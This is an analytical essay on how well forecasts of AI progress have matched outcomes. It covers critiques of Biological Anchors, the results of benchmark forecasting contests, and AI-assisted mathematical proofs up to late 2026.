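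The more serious problem was the choice of AlexNet. In a later study of about a hundred vision models, Epoch AI showed that the measured rate of progress can vary about tenfold depending on the level of performance required. Suppose an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach an easy score and a million to reach a hard one, while a new method needs 10 and 1,000. The new method is 10 times as efficient at reaching the easy score and 1,000 times as efficient at reaching the hard one. Matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, so it made progress look slow, whereas forecasts of human-level AI depend on the hardest targets.

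Epoch AI estimated that algorithmic progress in vision doubled effective compute every nine months, with a plausible range of 4 to 25 months. For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree more closely, at about 2.8, 3 and 4 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a wider range of two to six times a year. With physical compute growing 3.6 times a year, algorithmic progress of two times a year closes Cotra's gap in 14 years, and six times a year closes it in 9.

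### The critics and Alexander's half-defense

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in 2021. He did not trust the anchors, because the amount of computing a brain does needn't be related to the amount a future algorithm will need. He also expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant, much as many people could build an airplane in 1920 although nobody could in 1900. Since many people would be looking for such a method, he thought AI would probably arrive well before 2050.

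The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long trend toward cheaper computing, would continue. If it does, there will eventually be enough compute for almost anything, including a simulation of evolution. He added that the forecast for algorithms was based on one paper about image classifiers.

Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten defends about half of Biological Anchors. He argues that progress did come from compute, that effective compute was a sensible way to measure it, and that no new method of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by early 2026. He thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that the result depended on one or two guesses. He also credits Yudkowsky with expecting an earlier date. He thinks Biological Anchors would have been a remarkably good forecast if two of its inputs had been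 corrected.

Critics answered that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted, because they brought large gains without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. Others replied that long reasoning quickly comes to require a lot of compute, so the gain is limited compared with twelve orders of magnitude. Both sides are partly right. Reasoning models can do things that earlier tuning had not achieved, but they are still language models. They also appeared too late to explain why, since 2020, compute had grown and algorithms had improved faster than Cotra assumed.

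A better objection is to the averaging. Rough estimates often work because their errors partly cancel. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But this doesn't help if the inputs have no connection with the truth, which may be the case for a worm-based estimate of 10⁴¹. David Roodman raised a similar concern in April 2020, before the report came out (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*). He mainly criticized the report's "ecumenical" approach, which gives weight to many different anchors.

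Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out and that the choice of horizon matters little compared with the growth rate. The first claim is roughly right about the median, but the second is true only if growth is fast. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are five orders of magnitude apart, and crossing that gap takes 5 years with growth of 10.7 times a year but 13 years at Cotra's rate.

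### Whether the method or one number failed

A median date of 2050 can't be tested in 2026. Only the inputs can be checked so far, and the growth rate was clearly wrong. Correcting it doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up AI research, and Crox's corrections moved that model's date to about 2030. The faster growth rates alone moved it only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's much lower estimate of the compute needed, which is the part of the method that Yudkowsky distrusted most. Alexander notes that 2030 matches current opinion, but that isn't evidence that the model is right.

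The report was also too confident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider the most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2022 that it treated important rates as single fixed numbers. A range for algorithmic progress that included both 30% and 200% would have given much more weight to early dates and shown that this neglected input deserved more work.

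An admirer of the Biological Anchors report wrote that its framework makes hardly any assumptions, because someone who thinks data matter more than compute can enter different numbers. This flexibility makes the framework useful for organizing a disagreement, but it also means that a wrong forecast date can't refute it.

The anchors are easier to test. If the largest training runs of 2025 used 10²⁶ operations, and algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, those runs were equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in Cotra's terms. That already exceeds the median for the lifetime anchor, and AI had not transformed the world by then, so her decision to give that anchor only 5% weight looks sensible. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, the largest runs would pass the short-horizon median in about 2028 or 2029 and the medium-horizon median in about 2031.

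## Forecasting contests on AI benchmarks, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, several groups have collected short-term forecasts of the best scores on AI benchmarks and checked them against the results. These forecasts address much narrower questions than Cotra's date of 2050, but her forecast can't be checked yet.

### The MATH contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark was MATH, which consists of problems from school mathematics contests. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of them. Another was MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to postgraduate level. The third used video clips, and the fourth used images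 altered to fool the system.

The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the actual score was about 68%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on video, but slower on the altered images.

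The size of the forecasting error on MATH was partly due to chance. Google published the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic a day earlier. But the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, so they underestimated the pace of progress regardless of the due date.

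The prizes were small, so Hypermind's forecasters may not have tried very hard, and the interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter. To check this, Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, which had no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the best score in 2026 would beat Minerva's 2022 score. Machine-learning researchers would probably have done worse. Steinhardt had found the Hypermind forecasts for MATH surprisingly high, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

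The next round went better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he later scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH record had risen to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already give 74.2%.

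Minerva's result probably explains much of the forecasters' improvement on MATH. Before it, they had a top score of about 7% to extrapolate from, and afterwards they had 50% and a public warning not to underestimate progress. Some participants also had advance information. One commented on the results that they had skipped the MMLU question in two contests because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

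### Superforecasters and experts

A larger contest allows a direct comparison between superforecasters and experts. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast the answers to questions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that happened:

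| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The four errors are related, because better language models raised all the scores together. Anyone who underestimated language models was likely to be wrong on every row.

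The experts may also have led partly because more of them knew about a recent result. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would be above 55% in 2024. Minerva reached 50% at about the time those forecasts were due, and Steinhardt suspects that more of the experts had heard about it.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The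 AI results are therefore weak evidence that experts are better forecasters.

Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extrapolating the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. "No change" is a good forecast for such questions but a terrible one for AI benchmarks, so trend extrapolation is the harder rule to beat in AI.

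### A year of close forecasts

The AI Digest, a website that follows AI progress, asked its readers around the end of 2024 to forecast where AI would be a year later, and 421 people replied. Epoch AI published an analysis of the results, including these five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
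| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model announced while the survey was open, had already raised the SWE-Bench record to 71.7% and the FrontierMath record to about 24%.)

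These are impressive forecasts. They were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, a little high on SWE-Bench and a good deal too low only on Cybench and, to a lesser degree, OSWorld. Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Over the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 ranges did, or 81%. (Only about a third of those who answered gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful ones.)

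Most of the FrontierMath forecast's accuracy came from updates after o3 was announced. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward. Epoch AI suspects that forecasters got Cybench wrong partly because they considered how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend.

Respondents did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew 4.8-fold, so even the correct starting figure would have led them to predict at most $19.2 billion.

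The participants were an unusual group. Most came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. (Cotra took part and came third.) Even this group expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached.

### Todd's count, group by group

The writer Benjamin Todd scored several groups' forecasts against actual AI progress over the 18 months up to October 2026 and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated it (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

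Superforecasters and the general public made the least accurate forecasts. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. In one wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the median expert predicted a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

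Leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect progress sooner than it came, though Todd thinks they were only slightly off. If they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to eighteen months.

Todd was also too cautious. In August 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but they reached 94% in September 2026. He was better at predicting the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026. Models passed that in April, and Todd's guess of six hours looked about right.

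The most aggressive forecast Todd considered was *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. He cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. A reader discussing a review on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, mentions a figure of roughly 65% for the quantitative measures. *AI 2027* was therefore too fast overall, but it underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

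Todd's tally can't show that people always underestimate AI, because he picked the forecasts himself and the tally covers a single 18-month period of unusually quick progress. Most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

### Straight lines and curved ones

Todd blames his errors on two things. In early 2025 he did not know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he forecast a rate of progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as two points of progress, when it was more like a rise from 10% to 20%.

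Suppose, for example, that a model's odds of solving a problem triple every six months, starting from a score of 2%. Its scores will be 2%, 6%, 16%, 36%, 62% and 83%. A straight line through the first two scores gives a forecast of about 21% for the last, while extending the trend in the odds gives the correct 83%. Both methods continue the trend, but they use different scales, and the choice of scale matters particularly when a benchmark's scores are still near zero.

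ForecastBench scores AI models' predictions of real events. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported its results, and a linear extrapolation suggested that the models would match superforecasters about a year later. The statistician Nate Silver had recently guessed that this would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score on ForecastBench in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

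By July 2026 several models were statistically level with the superforecasters, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human score dated from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is fair, but a live contest produced a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, although the four best individual forecasters were still human.

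The 2028 date may still prove right for the stricter question, which requires winning rather than just drawing level. Even so, the straight-line extrapolation and Cowen's forecast have been far more accurate than Silver's.

### Predictions that came too early

In other tallies, forecasters made the opposite error and expected too much. Every year on the forum LessWrong, the writer jessicata collects public predictions about AI and checks the earlier ones. Of 11 predictions about 2025, one was correct, one was partly correct, and nine were false or mostly false. Eight of those nine overestimated progress. Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Someone else expected the AI agent Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another prediction was a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard benchmark, but the best score was 37.2%. The ninth,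 jessicata's own, underestimated progress on a word puzzle that reasoning models turned out to be able to solve.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next year. Its writers have graded 69 of them since 2018 and count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. They did best on what companies would build and sell, and worst on investment, geopolitics and hardware. They say most of the misses were errors of timing. In 2023, for example, they predicted that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, and this happened after the year was over.

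A hit rate of 48% is hard to judge. The writers grade their own predictions and attach no probabilities to them, so nobody can tell whether they were overconfident. They also choose unlikely events on purpose, and a forecaster who predicted that nothing unusual would happen could easily have scored higher.

Overconfidence can be detected before anyone knows the answers. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for each one they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. One question asked what share of human entrants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) showed that many of the ranges were so narrow and far apart that no possible result would fall inside more than half of the ranges. This was true for every question, both among people who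 expected AI to take everyone's job and among people who thought it was a fad.

### Who was asked, and about what

These records contradict each other less than they seem to, because they come from different people answering different questions.

A contest organizer asks everyone on a panel, including people who would never volunteer a prediction, whereas a tally of public predictions includes only people who chose to make one. jessicata admits that those people tend to expect a lot from AI. Similarly, publicly stated dates for human-level AI were about a decade earlier than those given in surveys.

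The length of the forecast also matters, because an underestimated growth rate produces a larger error each year. If someone expects revenue to grow 2.5-fold a year and it grows 4.8-fold, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.9 after one year and 3.7 after two. This is a problem for panels that forecast several years of benchmark scores. Short deadlines create a different problem. A prediction that a particular event will happen within twelve months fails if the event takes eighteen, even if the predictor had the direction right and the speed nearly right.

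Judging only from these records, I think the clearest difference between the good forecasts and the bad ones is whether a measured trend led toward the outcome being forecast.

The AI Digest's respondents had such trends for the benchmarks, and their forecasts were close. They overestimated public worry about AI, which had barely moved. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Nobody predicting the end of half of all white-collar jobs had measurements trending that way. Revenue fits this pattern less well, because it had a clear trend but the trend steepened.

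Forecasting crowds are not generally biased against change. A 2026 study of about a million resolved questions found that collective forecasts mostly matched how often events happened in 12 domains, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, 2026). Even in AI, forecasts can look balanced over a longer period. Alexander compared the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones with what had happened by 2023 and judged that the experts had got the overall pace "just right".

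### Why the skill may not carry over to breakthroughs

Forecasters in these contests were least accurate just before a jump in scores and much more accurate just after one. The clearest examples are Minerva's score on MATH and o3's score on FrontierMath, which are also the events in these contests that most resemble breakthroughs. Minerva may not have been a breakthrough, since it was a language model with extra training on mathematical text, but forecasters still failed to predict its score.

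A contest also needs questions written in advance. Steinhardt could ask about MATH because the benchmark already existed. If a new method lets AI do something that nobody has thought to test, the contest will have no forecasts of it to score.

Sempere describes a further problem, with rare events, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. Suppose a certain kind of breakthrough has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance that none happens in 20 years is then 67%. If none does, a forecaster who says 0% every year has a perfect Brier score, and one who correctly says 2% has a slightly worse one. Anyone choosing between them by their record would choose the wrong one, and would find out only when the breakthrough came. Sempere adds that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a useful habit for short-term questions and possibly a harmful one for long-term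 questions.

There is little evidence on long-range forecasts. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments first identified superforecasters, as saying that experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years ahead. A later study by Tetlock found a respectable Brier score of 0.07 for forecasts 25 years ahead, but those forecasts concerned slow-moving political variables, which are very different from breakthroughs.

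The contests provide no evidence that the most accurate short-term forecasters also have the best long-term views. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with how large people thought the long-term risks were. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later.

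One forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, foresaw something like a breakthrough, though he didn't give probabilities. In August 2021 Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a story about each year up to 2026. In his version of 2025, developers have lost interest in making models bigger and instead have them work for longer before they answer. That is a fair description of reasoning models, which hardly anyone was discussing in 2021. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview with Kokotajlo, covers what he got right and wrong. He also foresaw AI assistants and American restrictions on chips for China, though he dated the restrictions two years too late. He wrongly expected a flood of AI propaganda, an internet split along political lines and an end to the chip shortage.

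One accurate story is weak evidence that a forecasting method works, and Kokotajlo says he was partly lucky with the timing. But he worked by looking at existing language models and asking what engineers would obviously try next, which required no theorem or trend line.

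## Mathematics: from school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In June 2022 Minerva, a language model, startled forecasters by solving half of a set of school contest problems. In November 2026 a mathematician working with another language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. People recorded forecasts for many of the steps in between.

### How a reasoning model practices

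Minerva learned mathematics by predicting the next word of mathematical text. A reasoning model goes through a further stage of practice:

1. The model writes several separate solutions, say eight, to a problem whose answer the developers know.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. Training makes the words of the successful solutions slightly more probable and those of the failed ones slightly less.

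In a common version, the size of the adjustment depends on how far an attempt's reward is from the average. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. AlphaGo's policy network improved through self-play in much the same way.

Nobody shows the model how to reason at this stage. Habits such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach become more common because they occur more often in successful solutions.

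OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known model of this kind, in September 2024. It solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, on a single try, while the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method that raised one of its models from 15.6% to 71% on the same contest through practice alone, with no worked examples from people.

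### What the earlier papers showed

The ingredients had been public for years. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write 100 solutions to each school word problem and trained a second model to pick the best. This helped about as much as making the first model thirty times larger. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford published STaR, a method in which a model writes out its reasoning, trains on the attempts that reach the right answer, and repeats the process. STaR is close to the later method, except that it learns nothing from failed attempts.

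There were also public hints that OpenAI was working on this. In July 2023 Noam Brown, who had built the poker program Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm, announced that he was joining the company to generalize the methods behind such programs. That November, Reuters reported that an internal OpenAI project could solve grade-school mathematics problems and that some staff were excited about it.

An attentive outsider could therefore have expected something like o1, and Kokotajlo had described the general idea in 2021. The size of the jump was harder to predict. With STaR, a small model scored 10.7% on school word problems, compared with 5.8% after ordinary training, which gave little reason to expect a rise from 12% to 74% on a much harder test.

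No theory predicted the size of the improvement either. The mathematics behind the training rule guarantees that small enough adjustments will, on average, increase the reward, but it doesn't show how far the improvement will go before it stalls.

The old idea of learning from practice suddenly worked, probably because ordinary training had made models good enough to succeed now and then. If a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 tries, 64 attempts have only a 6% chance of including a success to learn from. If it solves the problem once in 20 tries, the chance is 96%. But this is an explanation after the fact, and nobody seems to have used it in 2022 to predict a date.

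### The olympiad forecasts of 2021

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems over two days, each worth seven points. In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky, who disagreed about whether AI would advance smoothly, discussed whether an AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025. Christiano settled on a probability of about 8%, while Yudkowsky said at least 16%. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later gave a lower probability than either.

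In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a reasoning model had scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. The models worked in ordinary language under the contestants' time limits. Neither solved the sixth and hardest problem. Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

The result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky, with a likelihood ratio of about 2. On this evidence alone, someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one. Both men had thought gold unlikely.

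Progress toward gold was also smoother than the odds suggest. In July 2024, two DeepMind systems had together scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold threshold, though they took up to three days on some problems and people had to translate the questions into a formal language. That result gave a year's warning, as one would expect from Christiano's general view.

### FrontierMath

Olympiad problems are hard, but clever teenagers can solve them with known techniques. In November 2024 Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished problems that would take specialists hours or days. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. Two Fields medalists commented on the problems' difficulty. Terence Tao thought they would "resist AIs for several years at least", and Timothy Gowers said getting even one right was "well beyond what we can do now". But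 they had looked at some of the hardest problems, and about a quarter of the set was closer to olympiad or undergraduate level.

| Date | Best score | Odds of solving a problem |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | 0.02 |
| December 2024 | about 24% | 0.32 |
| December 2025 | 40.7% | 0.69 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 15.7 |

Tao's "several years" turned out to be less than two. Todd had expected 32% by the end of 2026 and later regretted not thinking in odds, but using odds alone would not have fixed the forecast. Extending the trend in the odds from November 2024 through December 2025 gives about 89% for September 2026, close to the actual result. Starting the trend one month later, after o3's result, gives about 55%. A forecaster at the end of 2025 had to judge whether o3's jump was part of the trend or a one-time gain, and could not tell from the data.

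OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems, so people reasonably wondered whether its scores reflected real ability. In 2026, AI systems began to solve problems whose answers nobody knew, which leaves little doubt that AI's mathematical ability in general is real.

### A 60% chance by 2040

The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the remaining six. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

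A quarter of the experts gave at least even odds by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". The problem later turned out to be Navier–Stokes. One expert with a low forecast cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of them.

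Many of the low forecasters argued that these problems require new concepts, and that language models can only apply known techniques. Several thought a different kind of AI would be necessary. Others pointed to the base rate of one solution in 25 years, or to the prize rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication. The last argument concerns when someone will collect the money, so some of the low numbers may be answers to a different question. (In early December 2026 the prizes for the AI-assisted solutions were still unclaimed, as Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported.)

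### The summer and autumn of 2026

AI solved its first Millennium problem a year after the survey. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). They worked for 88 hours, and Daily Baltic reports an estimated cost of at least $10 million. A computer checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough for a program to verify every step.

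Hassabis's date was only about two months too early, although a rival company reached the milestone first. His was the closest published forecast, and he was describing his own project rather than extrapolating from a trend or a theory.

Journalists following the problem had less warning. In June, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported that new results challenged AI's promise in this area and suggested "a more human path forward". The AI agents then succeeded with an approach called forcing, which the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Their work was a theoretical precursor to the proof, yet Córdoba told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock".

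Other results came quickly. In May an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 in July to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once.

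Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the superforecasters on the LEAP panel still gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The panel's experts had earlier given a 10% chance that the first one would be solved by 2027. If both forecasts had been well calibrated, the chance of both events happening would have been about 1%. The forecasts came from different groups, so no one forecaster made both mistakes, but the superforecasters' mistake is more telling because they already knew about Navier–Stokes.

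### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function. For large enough inputs *s*, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½.

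This matters because the zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a simple estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. If the hypothesis holds, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million there, and a similar limit applies however far one counts.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but improved a lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Both statements may have been accurate about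 the techniques, but they were poor guides to when a proof would come, because AI had just made its first major advance on prime numbers, as the Scientific American article noted.

On 20 November Alpöge announced in a statement, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that, by his account, he steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The work took months of repeated attempts with expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results had come from a single prompt (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis,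 checked in Lean*).

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper, because his written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled and proved the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the logic. Alpöge's code also proves a generalized version that covers a family of similar functions.

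Experts disagreed more about how the proof was announced than about whether it was correct. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) collects many of their reactions. James Maynard, a Fields medalist, said the proof could rank among "the absolute pinnacles of mathematical results" once people understood it. Steven Strogatz of Cornell called Alpöge and Claude "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that mathematics is about the question of why something is true and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". Brian Conrad of Stanford found it outrageous to publish a proof without fully understanding it.

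No well-known forecast seems to have come close. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and prediction markets gave low odds. In June 2026, the 17 forecasters on a Metaculus (2024) question gave a median date of December 2035 for AI to solve any Millennium problem. That question required the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, so a late date was more reasonable.

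Tao had given a good reason for doubt in March. He said mathematicians prize such problems because they are fairly sure that a solution will require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. After a first look at the proof, he wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) that it appears to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory and geometry. He may have been right about what a proof required and only misjudged how soon AI could supply it.

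### A limit that nobody had proved

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns the limits of computing, specifically for 3-SAT, a logic problem with yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions. Each condition states a value for each of three variables, and at least one of them must have its stated value. The problem is to determine whether any choice of values meets every condition.

With *n* variables there are 2^*n* combinations to try, or about 10³⁰ when *n* is 100. The best algorithms with proven limits on their running time needed roughly 1.31^*n* steps, or about 5 × 10¹¹ for 100 variables, but each extra variable still multiplies the work by a fixed factor. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that this is unavoidable. Under their hypothesis, for some fixed *c* greater than 1, every algorithm needs at least *c*^*n* steps on the hardest cases.

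On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation with a Lean proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of another refutation on 16 October with no human input.

In the new algorithms, the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. If it grew like the square root of *n*, for example, going from 100 variables to 10,000 would raise it from 10 to 100, instead of from 100 to 10,000. The result concerns very large problems, so it does not necessarily make everyday logic puzzles easier to solve. The more famous P versus NP question, which asks whether a far faster kind of algorithm exists, remains open.

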